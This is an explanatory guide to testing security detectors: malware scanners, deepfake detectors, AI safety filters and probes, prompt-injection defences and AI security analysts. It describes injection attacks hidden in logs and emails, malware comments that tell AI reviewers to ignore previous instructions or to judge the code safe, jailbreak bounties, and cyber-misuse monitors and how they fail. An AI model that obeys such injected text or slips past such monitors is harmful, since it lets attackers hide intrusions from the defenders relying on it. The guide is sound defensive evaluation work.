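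The attack success rate usually covers only malware that the detector caught before the attacker changed it, so a detector that catches very little can look very robust. Herzog and colleagues built a version of one detector that no attack evaded, but its F1 was 13 out of 100. Li and colleagues point out that detectors are also hard to compare fairly, because each catches different files and so faces attacks on different files. They attacked only files that all nine versions of their detector had caught. This made the comparison fair but left as few as 54 files in some months, and those were the easiest to detect.

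### Tests of deployed products

Google researchers tested Gmail's malware scanning with the Gmail team's permission. Gmail sends attachments to scanners that specialise in particular file types, and a model called Magika helps identify the type. If Magika misidentifies it, an unsuitable scanner checks the file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that, across seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify the type in 90% of cases without breaking the files.

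The 90% figure covers Magika alone. Gmail has other defences, so it wouldn't necessarily have delivered 90% of altered malware. The researchers tested the whole system by sending a malicious PDF, which popular antivirus scanners already missed, from one of their accounts to another, and it arrived. The file had no extension, so some recipients' computers might not have opened it. The test showed that a malicious file could get through Gmail, but a single delivery isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

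The tests that followed are a good example of the fourth stage, the retest. Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so anyone could practise on it. One possible fix was to retrain the model privately from a different random start. Attacks that changed 10 bytes and were developed on one such model fooled another only 35% of the time, down from about 90%. But when the researchers gave the attacker more substitute models to practise on, the success rate rose back towards the original level. Testers who repeated only the old attack would have approved a fix that gave little protection against the stronger one.

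Google eventually deployed a version that scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it. An attacker with 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, compared with 13 bytes to succeed 90% of the time against the earlier version. The two results are not strictly comparable, because only the first attacker had the actual model, but they do reflect what outsiders could do before and after the fix. If the key leaked, much of the protection would be lost.

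In 2025, the security company Outflank tested an AI attacker against Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial product that monitors computers for attacks. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to write programs that evade the product. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* reports that the model succeeded about 8% of the time after three months of work, and Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* puts the cost at around $1,600.

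At an 8% success rate, a dozen independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one evasion. Real attempts are less independent, and each failure risks alerting the victim. The 8% figure describes one product in mid-2025. Outflank then released the model publicly, so Microsoft could use its output to improve the product, and AI models have since become far more capable. The figure is best taken as evidence that a small team could evade the product cheaply, rather than as an estimate of the current rate.

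### Does training on attacks make a detector robust?

The most common fix is adversarial training, in which the owner adds the successful attacks to the training data, labels them malicious and retrains the detector. Suppliers may then describe the detector as robust, but the results below show that its robustness depends heavily on which attack the tester uses next. The rates are shares of the malware that the detector caught before the attack.

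| Study | Attacks used in training | Attacks used in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues | REPLICANT | REPLICANT | 9.9% |
| | REPLICANT | An older attack | 16.3% |
| | The older attack | The older attack | 35.6% |
| | The older attack | REPLICANT | 62.4% |
| | REPLICANT with half of the available code fragments | REPLICANT with the same half | 8.7% |
| | REPLICANT with half of the available code fragments | REPLICANT with all of them | 91.3% |
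| Li and colleagues | MalGuise | MalGuise | 5.1% |
| | MalGuise | Direct changes to the features | 100% |

Adversarial training works against attacks like those in the training data. In the study by McFadden and colleagues, the strongest attackers evaded detection nearly every time before this training. Training on REPLICANT's attacks also protected against the older attack, probably because REPLICANT tries many different combinations during its own training, while the older attack mostly reuses a few. But the protection largely disappeared when the attacker got new fragments. Criminals can keep finding new harmless code to copy, so an owner should leave some kinds of change out of the training and use them only in the retest.

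The 100% in the last row should be read cautiously, because direct changes to the features may not correspond to any working program. Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case and found that training on direct changes to the features gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, which does alter working programs. This result is more worrying for an owner, because researchers can make such training data quickly and may be tempted to rely on it. Protection was narrow even within one kind of attack. At a false alarm rate of 2%, one version of the detector, trained on small changes to the features, failed 70% of the time on average against changes up to four times as large.

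Training on attacks can make a detector less accurate on ordinary files, and the owner's choice of threshold determines how much of the loss appears as missed malware and how much as false alarms. Li and colleagues held the false alarm rate at 0.5%, 1% or 2%, so the whole loss appeared as missed malware. For the version in the table, trained on altered copies of recent malware only, the detection rate fell by at most 4 percentage points. When the researchers altered the older malware in the training data too, it fell by 32 to 44 points, and each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of about 15 minutes. To keep the original detection rate, an owner would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. McFadden and colleagues report that the first month's F1 fell from 80 to 75, which doesn't show how much of the loss came from false alarms. In the Gmail study, training on attacks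 that changed 10 bytes cut Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15 bytes cut it below 90%. Google's researchers decided not to pursue it.

Retraining against drift can undo the benefit of hardening. When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors every month with ordinary new apps, the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh attacks to each update kept it at 0.6%, with almost no loss of F1. The attackers kept using the strategies they had learned at the start instead of adapting to the updated detectors, so a determined opponent would probably succeed more often. The bank should retest a hardened detector after each routine update, even if nobody meant to change its defences.

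Many detectors in effect add up the evidence for and against a file, so an attacker can outweigh the malicious parts with enough harmless material. Instead of training a detector on such attacks, Herzog and colleagues designed one, MalSets, whose score can never fall when someone adds material to a file. For each internal measure, MalSets keeps the highest value that any single part of the file produces, then combines these values using only weights of zero or more. In tests of five kinds of attack that add material, none evaded it.

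MalSets scored lower than a similar design without the guarantee, with an F1 of 38 compared with 48 over 30 months with monthly updates, but it still beat ten of twelve existing detectors. The guarantee covers only attacks that add to a program. Attackers can also delete or disguise parts of a program, and the researchers did not study those attacks.

### Deepfakes shown to a camera and deepfakes inserted after it

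Suppose the bank also lets people open accounts through an app that checks their faces. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a photo, a mask or a screen showing a deepfake in front of the phone's camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and inserts the fake video into the data that the app receives.

Fakes shown on a screen and inserted videos need separate tests because different parts of the system have to stop them. A system that stops every fake on a screen may still let every inserted video through. A fake on a screen may have glare, a visible edge or a flat appearance, which a detector can learn to look for. An inserted video has none of these signs, so either the app has to detect that the video didn't come from a real camera, or the detector has to find traces of the forgery itself.

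For presentation attacks, testers need people, masks, several models of phone and different kinds of light, and they should record the combination used in each attempt. For injection attacks, they need a test phone or a copy of the app where they can replace the camera's output. Uploading video files directly to the detector skips the app's own checks. Banks in Hong Kong have tried out defences against deepfakes in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator can ask for both kinds of test.

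Biometric testing has its own names for the two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, which equals 100% minus the detection rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people the system rejects as attackers, which is the false alarm rate. As with any detector, testers must measure both rates at the same threshold.

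Testers should report the APCER for each type of attack. If the system accepts none of 100 printed photos and 20 of 100 masks, the average is 10%, but attackers will soon settle on masks and succeed 20% of the time. Testers should also report results for inserted videos separately. They should measure the BPCER on people with the same range of ages, skin tones and phones as the bank's customers, because a low average can hide a group that the system often rejects.

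### Deepfakes found in the wild

Most deepfake detectors do very well on the collections that researchers build for them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors on material that people had come across themselves. The test set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, real and fake, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Most of it came from social media users, journalists and others who suspected a fake and wanted to check.

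The researchers tested nine freely available detectors and measured how often each rated a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item. Guessing would score 50%. The detectors had scored between 87% and 100% on their original test collections, but they scored between 43% and 63% on the new material, so some did no better than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better. The researchers tested 22 models from seven companies that had agreed to take part, and none reached 90% accuracy:

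| Material | Accuracy of the best commercial model | Share of fakes it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% |
| Images | 82% | 71% |

The audio result probably overstates the commercial detectors' performance. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labeled it fake only if a person heard signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The commercial detectors therefore helped set the labels they were scored against. In another respect, the test was harder than daily use, because people tend to submit items that they can't judge for themselves. The researchers left out files that a detector failed to process. The bank can't do that, because its app must accept or reject every customer.

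Retraining on 60% of the new material greatly improved the free detectors. On the remaining 40%, the best free video detector reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%, close to the commercial products. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the companies' advantage may lie mainly in their training data. But some weaknesses remained. Background music, which makers of deepfakes often add anyway, lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18% and made them miss more fakes. Video detectors struggled when only some of the faces were fake, or when the forger had altered something other than a face.

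*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises several later studies with similar results. In one, the accuracy of leading detectors fell towards chance on a set of images that had deceived people. In another, simple changes to image quality defeated most free detectors. Audits of commercial products on real political deepfakes, and blind tests of public detection websites, also found worse performance on real cases than on the standard collections.

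None of this gives the bank an error rate for its app. Political speeches and social media clips differ from the short video a customer records on a phone, and the app can check the phone and the camera as well as the picture. The bank should ask the supplier for results from the app itself, with separate figures for fakes shown to the camera and fakes inserted after the camera. It should also save the fakes its staff discover, with their dates, and keep the newest out of the training data so it can use them in the next test.

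## Testing AI filters and AI security analysts

A tester who alters malware has to check that the program still runs. Similarly, a tester who hides a question from a language model's filter has to check that the model's answer is still good, because the attack can also confuse the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this effect with a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Counting only what the filter missed would make both attacks look like complete successes.

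### How the targets work

An input classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if its harm score passes a threshold. Because each classifier reads only half of the conversation, attackers learned to split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or to have the model answer in coded language that made sense only next to the question. Anthropic then moved to an exchange classifier, which reads both the message and the answer.

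A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes at every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. One odd token could push p over the threshold, so Anthropic averages the total over several tokens. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. But only someone with access to the model's activations can add a probe.

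Prompt-injection detectors protect models that read outside material, such as email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared three detectors. A text classifier looks for wording typical of attacks. A language-model judge assesses whether the material contains an attack. TaskTracker, a kind of probe, compares the model's activations before and after it reads the material to check whether its task has changed. The researchers also tested spotlighting, a preventive method that marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.

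An AI security analyst is a program that collects logs, emails or a suspicious file and prompts a language model to produce a verdict, a summary or a recommendation based on them. Some can also act, for example by closing an alert or locking an account.

A weakness can also lie in the software around a classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that one participant in a test of Anthropic's first filter seemed to have broken it completely because of a software fault. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but the fault let through up to 128 more tokens.

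### Why fixed attack lists overstate safety

As with malware detectors, replaying a fixed list of known attacks can make a filter look stronger than it is, especially if its developers trained it on similar attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that defences which had passed fixed tests failed against attacks adapted to them.

Even switching to a newer list of attacks can change the results. Fewer than 5% of the attacks in older benchmarks, which typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from templates, succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it with attacks that people had written in a contest, 32% succeeded. For GPT-5, the success rate rose from at most 0.2% on the older agent benchmarks to 22.8% on the contest attacks. The contest attacks were also a fixed list by then, written to beat other models,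 so an attacker who adapted to SecAlign or GPT-5 might succeed more often.

A list of test attacks can also be out of date. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) built a simple simulator of an AI analyst from earlier published results. It predicted that blunt orders to ignore previous instructions would hide 92% of attacks. When they tested a real model, GPT-4o mini, those orders never worked, but text that impersonated an administrator fooled it 68% of the time. A test that used only blunt orders would have given this model a perfect score.

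### The LLMail-Inject contest

Microsoft researchers and their partners ran LLMail-Inject in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it an email. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past the defences, and make the assistant send a message with the required address and content. At the hardest level, the message also had to include a confidential figure from someone else's email.

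The organisers told participants how the defences worked and gave feedback on every attempt, though participants never saw the assistant's replies. In all, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded.

That low rate hides how often a persistent team got through:

| Defence | Stored attacks caught | Average failed attempts before a team's first success | Teams that succeeded at the hardest level |
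|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 76% | 159 | 44% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 506 | 32% |
| Several combined | 99.8% | Not reported | 17% |

The first column comes from a replay of about 25,000 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant send a message, whether or not a defence had caught them. The last column covers teams that tried the hardest level against GPT-4o mini. The combined defences in the contest included spotlighting, which the replay left out.

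The judge caught 99.4% of the stored attacks, yet almost a third of the teams eventually beat it, because each team needed only one success and could try hundreds of times, learning from its failures. A buyer who saw only the 99.4% figure would expect far more protection than the judge gave against a determined team. The judge did make attacks much more laborious, which matters if each failure risks exposing the attacker, though failures carried no penalty in the contest.

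Evading a detector also made attacks weaker. About 19% of the detected emails made the assistant try to send a message, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Testers should therefore count an attack as successful only if the same email evades the detector and works on the assistant, as the contest did, instead of measuring the two rates separately and multiplying them.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. After that, no one beat GPT-4o mini with all the defences in place. Because the organisers made these changes together, it's unclear which helped most. The contest also covered only one kind of harmful action. Both target models were small, and Phi-3 often couldn't handle spotlighting's odd formatting, so an attack could fail because the assistant no longer worked properly.

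The contest attacks can still be used to generate new ones. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks into 12 families and write 500 new attacks from them. Without any feedback or revision, 18% of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. A tester could put the same model in a loop where it revises its attacks based on feedback, to see how far these rates rise.

### Anthropic's filter before and after public exposure

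Anthropic has tested several versions of its filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In the first large test, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours).

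The prototype, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. The company then built a practical version, which refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and used 23% more computing, as mentioned earlier. The refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. In the paper by Sharma and colleagues, this version faced only automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% without the filter to 4.4% with it. People spent thousands of hours testing the prototype, but a reader of the paper's summary could easily think they tested the version with the low refusal rate.

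In February 2025 Anthropic put a filtered model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A five-day test would have missed all four. The prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, may also have affected the results.

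The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic judge on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. In real use, Anthropic could have updated the filter and investigated people who kept triggering it.

The judges made mistakes in both tests. In the first, many of the best-scoring participants exploited the grading by asking a vaguer, harmless version of the question or by getting a very long answer that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. In the public test, the automatic judge refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 0.26% would have had a different result if Anthropic had rerun the judge.

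Anthropic then compared four designs, again with paid attackers. It counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
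| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in compute. Anthropic says the final design adds about 1% to the compute used by one of its larger models. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which uses more compute.

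When Anthropic measured the older design again for this comparison, it refused 0.073%, so the new design's final 0.05% is only about a third lower. Anthropic reports a fall of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it had published for the first filter. Much of the rest of that fall probably came from other changes, such as different thresholds.

The evidence that the last design is also the most robust is fairly weak. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average. If weaknesses turned up independently, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. A bounty can also miss major weaknesses. The third design's paid attackers found no universal jailbreak, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

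Automated attackers have since outperformed the people who take part in bounties. In October 2026, Anthropic compared its own automated attacker with bounties it had run between April and September on filters against biological weapons. The comparison covered eight questions for each of three generations of filter. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic hasn't yet published the details, so outsiders can't tell how much computing the attacker used or whether it relied on access that a criminal wouldn't have. Even so, developers can no longer assume that a filter that withstood 2,000 hours of human attacks would hold for long against a well-equipped opponent. New tests should include an automated attacker and report its computing budget.

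### Monitoring activations for cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is harder to filter than chemical weapons misuse because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. The harm may also appear only after an agent has worked for hours on a task that began harmlessly. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI tested a probe designed to detect such misuse. They built it for the company's own model, Beam.

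The probe, called ICP, has about 350,000 parameters and scores every token that Beam reads or writes. Unlike the simple probe above, it keeps a running memory of the conversation, so the same command can get a different score if it follows a request to attack a named company. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages, each a single request, action or explanation. Labelling each passage separately lets the probe learn to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it.

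Much of the training data came from an automated attacker that uses a language model to control the conversation with Beam. The attacker can send messages and change the results of Beam's tools before Beam reads them. It can also go back to an earlier point and try another route, with a memory of the abandoned routes that Beam doesn't have.

The researchers tested this attacker on 100 harmful objectives held out from training, and compared it with PAIR, an older method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt. Each could query Beam up to 256 times per objective. The new attacker achieved 84 objectives and PAIR achieved 54. The new attacker had achieved half of the objectives after 30 queries on each, while PAIR needed 131. Both attackers faced Beam's own defences in this experiment, so the 84% success rate applies to Beam and is not a failure rate for the probe.

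The researchers tested the probe on 6,282 recorded sessions, using thresholds that had flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set. They also tested language models as text monitors, which read the conversation and score each passage. Kimi K3 detected more harmful passages than the other two.

| Measure | ICP | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
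| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The two monitors are almost equal at recognising a harmful session. The probe is better at finding where the harm is, but the gap between 93.1% and 72.7% overstates its lead because the probe also flagged more harmless passages. Most of those false alarms came from sessions that contained harm elsewhere. ICP flagged 21% of the harmless passages in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless sessions. A language model supplied the labels, and when the researchers read a selection of the supposed false alarms, many did look harmful.

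If a 5.4% false alarm rate is too high, the owner can raise the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless sessions, ICP still caught 80.2% of harmful sessions but only 65% of harmful passages. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on who is using the model. The test contained many harmless sessions that resembled attacks. The threshold that flagged 5.4% of the test's harmless sessions flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

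A monitor meant to stop an attack must also send its alert in time. In 28% of harmful sessions, ICP's first alert came after the first harmful passage had ended, and in 6% it never came. Speed is not the obstacle, since running the probe on its own extra processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

In another test, the researchers replayed attacks by Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of 15,507 attacks on Beam had succeeded. ICP would have flagged most of these by the end of the answer, leaving 0.56% of all attacks successful and unflagged. The improvement is smaller when counted by goal. Shade had pursued 88 kinds of harmful behaviour and succeeded at least once in 77 of them. With the probe, 16 would still have had at least one unflagged success.

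Shade adapted to Beam but not to the probe, which wasn't in place during the attacks, so the probe was tested on a fixed list of attacks. The obvious next test is to run the 100 objectives again with the probe on and tell the attacker when the probe raises an alert. Until then, 0.56% is best read as the rate against attackers who don't know about the probe.

The results also depend on the training data. A version trained only on the automated attacker's sessions did well on new sessions of the same kind, but scored 0.70 on sessions from real use and outside suppliers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding sessions from those two sources to the training data raised the score to 0.84. On single requests outside a longer session, the language-model monitors caught nearly as much as ICP with about half the false alarms. Owners should test a monitor on their own traffic before trusting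 any of these rates.

### Scoring the request and the response separately

Whether a filter was right to block an exchange depends on both what the user wanted and what the model would have supplied. Scale AI, which tests models for developers and governments, therefore gives each exchange two scores. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that graders score the request before seeing the response. Otherwise, a more dangerous response would make the same request look more malicious.

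The second score measures how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, which graders judge by what the user would still have to do. Working code scores higher than an explanation because the user only has to find a target, not write the code as well. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that together make a working tool count as a working tool.

The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. Suppose a model writes a working scanner. Scale AI rates the failure as critical if the user named a victim, but only as medium if the user wanted to scan code of their own. For a request that names a victim, even describing the method counts as a failure.

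In September 2026 the company ran 1,849 prompts on six models and used a language model to judge the responses. An open-weight model did worst, giving a harmful and usable response to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The test used only single prompts from a fixed list, so a persistent attacker could expect more success against all six.

The method also catches filters that block too much. Testers write four prompts on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A filter that blocks all four would get a perfect score on a list of harmful prompts but fail this test, as would any filter that reacts only to the topic. This matters a great deal for filters on cyber requests, because most people who ask for such help are developers, students and defenders.

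### When the evidence carries the attack

An attacker can put a prompt injection in the evidence an AI analyst examines. For instance, a web server's log records the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. An attacker can put instructions to the AI in either one, so that the log entry recording the break-in attempt also contains the text meant to hide it.

To test this, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 of which recorded attacks such as attempts to guess passwords. They added a short text to each malicious entry, in a field that an outsider can write to. GPT-4o mini then gave a verdict, wrote a summary or recommended a response. The researchers counted how often the output hid the attack, played it down or advised doing nothing.

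The researchers tried four kinds of text. Blunt orders to ignore instructions rarely worked, and text that only looked encoded never did. The other two were false authority, which claims to come from an administrator, and forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by an official conclusion. The table shows how often these two succeeded without a defence and when the model's output was restricted to a few set choices, the tested defence that worked best on average.

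| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, restricted output | Forged structure, no defence | Forged structure, restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summary | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommended response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

Forged structure changed few verdicts but corrupted nearly every summary, so a test that checked only verdicts would have missed the worst problem. The corrupted summaries usually left out the attack or downplayed it. They rarely called the event harmless, so a check that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

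No defence was best at everything. Marking each field as untrusted data cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on verdicts to 15%, compared with 33% for restricting the output, but it did little to protect summaries. An owner therefore has to test a defence on the task the agent will do.

The percentages will not apply to current products. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer models may resist these particular texts much better. The logs were artificial, and the model couldn't act on its conclusions. The attackers also had no chance to revise their text, which made the test too easy on the model.

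### Malware with messages for AI

Attackers already put such messages in real malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early case from June 2025, a prototype with text telling any AI that read it to ignore its previous instructions. It failed against the models Check Point tested. Koi's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* describes a malicious package for programmers that included a sentence saying the code was legitimate and tested. The sentence had no function in the program. Koi doesn't know whether it ever fooled a security tool. The 17,000 downloads don't show that it did, because people may have installed the package without scanning it.

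More recent malware samples are designed to stop the AI from answering at all. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* analyses one that opens with material a model is supposed to refuse to discuss. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports that the trick can work on a scanner that feeds the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. The model may refuse before it reaches the malicious part. Conventional scanning rules still work because they don't depend on a model reading the file.

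The best measurements come from Cloudflare, whose customers can run small programs on its network. In March 2026 its staff found a script containing thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, that assured AI reviewers the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes how the staff then inserted similar comments into 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to judge them, in 18,400 calls altogether.

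Adding reassuring comments to the scripts lowered one model's detection rate but often raised the others'. With 20 comments, one cheaper model's rate fell from 90% to 67%. Another's rose from 65% to 75%, and reached 91% with 1,000 comments, because the model treated the repeated assurances as a sign of fraud. The three most advanced models detected the scripts at least as well with comments as without.

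Cloudflare also concludes that comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file, since detection in that group averaged 53%, compared with 67% for the original scripts. File size probably explains most of this difference. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models were already bad at large files. They detected just 18% of the scripts over 3 megabytes without added comments, and adding 20 comments lowered that rate by only 5 points. A tester should compare each file with its own unaltered version, and should include some malicious code buried in a large amount of ordinary code, since this can evade detection without any message to the AI.

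### Wrong verdicts and wrong actions

Suppose the bank gives the first review of held messages to an AI agent, which can release a message, delete it or leave it for a person. The testers send each of 100 phishing messages to a copy of the agent twice, once unchanged and once with added text meant to influence the agent. Any difference between the two results, beyond the agent's normal variation from run to run, is due to the added text. The testers also add the same text to harmless messages, because an attacker might want the agent to delete genuine mail. Then they let an attacker revise the text, using only the feedback that the threat model allows.

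The testers record the agent's verdict and, from the mail server, what happened to the message. Invented results for the 100 altered messages might look like this:

| Agent's verdict | Message deleted or still held | Message released |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 80 | 2 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless | 3 | 5 |
| No verdict | 1 | 2 |

The agent released ten messages, but it had called only five of them harmless. It also wrongly called three other messages harmless, but those stayed held, perhaps because a fixed rule required a person to check any link to a new website. If the bank counted only "harmless" verdicts, it would report eight failures and miss the five messages released with other verdicts. Fixing wrong verdicts requires a better model or better separation of evidence from instructions. When the agent takes the wrong action after a correct verdict, the problem is probably in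 its tools or permissions.

The "suspicious" row matters even when the message stays held. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI malware analysts, counts a downgrade from malicious to suspicious as a partial success for the attacker, because people usually review malicious cases first. The bank should report these downgrades separately and check how much longer the downgraded messages wait.

The last row shows why the bank must decide in advance what happens when the agent refuses or returns something unreadable. In Cloudflare's experiment, two of the most advanced models sometimes failed to give a usable verdict on scripts with 1,000 comments. If the mail system delivers messages that have no verdict, an attacker only has to make the agent fail to get a message through. The bank can prevent this by holding such messages for a person to review, as long as its analysts can handle the extra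 work if an attacker sends thousands of them.

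## Measuring the result

When the test ends, the bank has counted the messages caught, missed and wrongly held, and the campaigns that succeeded. It still has to work out what these counts predict about daily use, how far chance could have affected them, and whether it can compare them with anyone else's.

### How many alarms are real

Three numbers determine this. The base rate b is the share of all messages that are malicious, d is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate. Then:

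share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The numerator is the share of all messages that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. Suppose a filter detects 99% of phishing with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The table shows the results for a million messages on the bank's usual day, on a quiet day with only 100 phishing messages, and on a quiet day when attackers have found a way to cut the detection rate to 60%.

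| | Usual day | Quiet day | Quiet day, successful evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 990 | 99 | 60 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All alarms | 1,989 | 1,099 | 1,060 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 50% | 9% | 6% |

The filter performs equally well on the first two days, but on the quiet day ten of every eleven alarms are false. A supplier's claim that "half of our alarms are real" therefore means little without the base rate of attacks.

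The last column is more worrying because misses have risen from 1 to 40, yet the analysts see only 39 fewer alarms. If false alarms occur independently, their daily number typically varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so nobody would notice the extra misses from the number of alarms. The share of delivered mail that is harmless wouldn't reveal them either, because it would be about 99.99% on the quiet day even if the filter caught nothing.

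*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to a small network that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. Cutting its detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, but raising its false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than misses do.

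His inputs were educated guesses, but later measurements support the same conclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a real security operations centre (the team that handles a company's alerts) that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Counting that last group as false alarms greatly changes the false alarm rate, so a report has to define the term and specify whether the rate is per record, per message or per incident.

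### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the formula gives 63%. It is correct, but testers often misapply it by treating the average success rate they measured over many scenarios (a scenario being one target, pretext and technique) as the chance in every scenario.

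Two filters can both let through 1% of attacks on average but fail in different ways. Suppose every scenario has a 1% chance of getting past the first filter on each attempt, while one scenario in a hundred always gets past the second and the rest never do. If an attacker tries each scenario 100 times, about 63% of scenarios will succeed at least once against the first filter, but still only 1% against the second. If the attacker instead tries 100 randomly chosen scenarios once each, the chance of getting through at least once is about 63% for either filter. Repeating a scenario therefore doesn't help against the second filter, but trying different ones does. The average rate alone doesn't show which kind of filter is in place.

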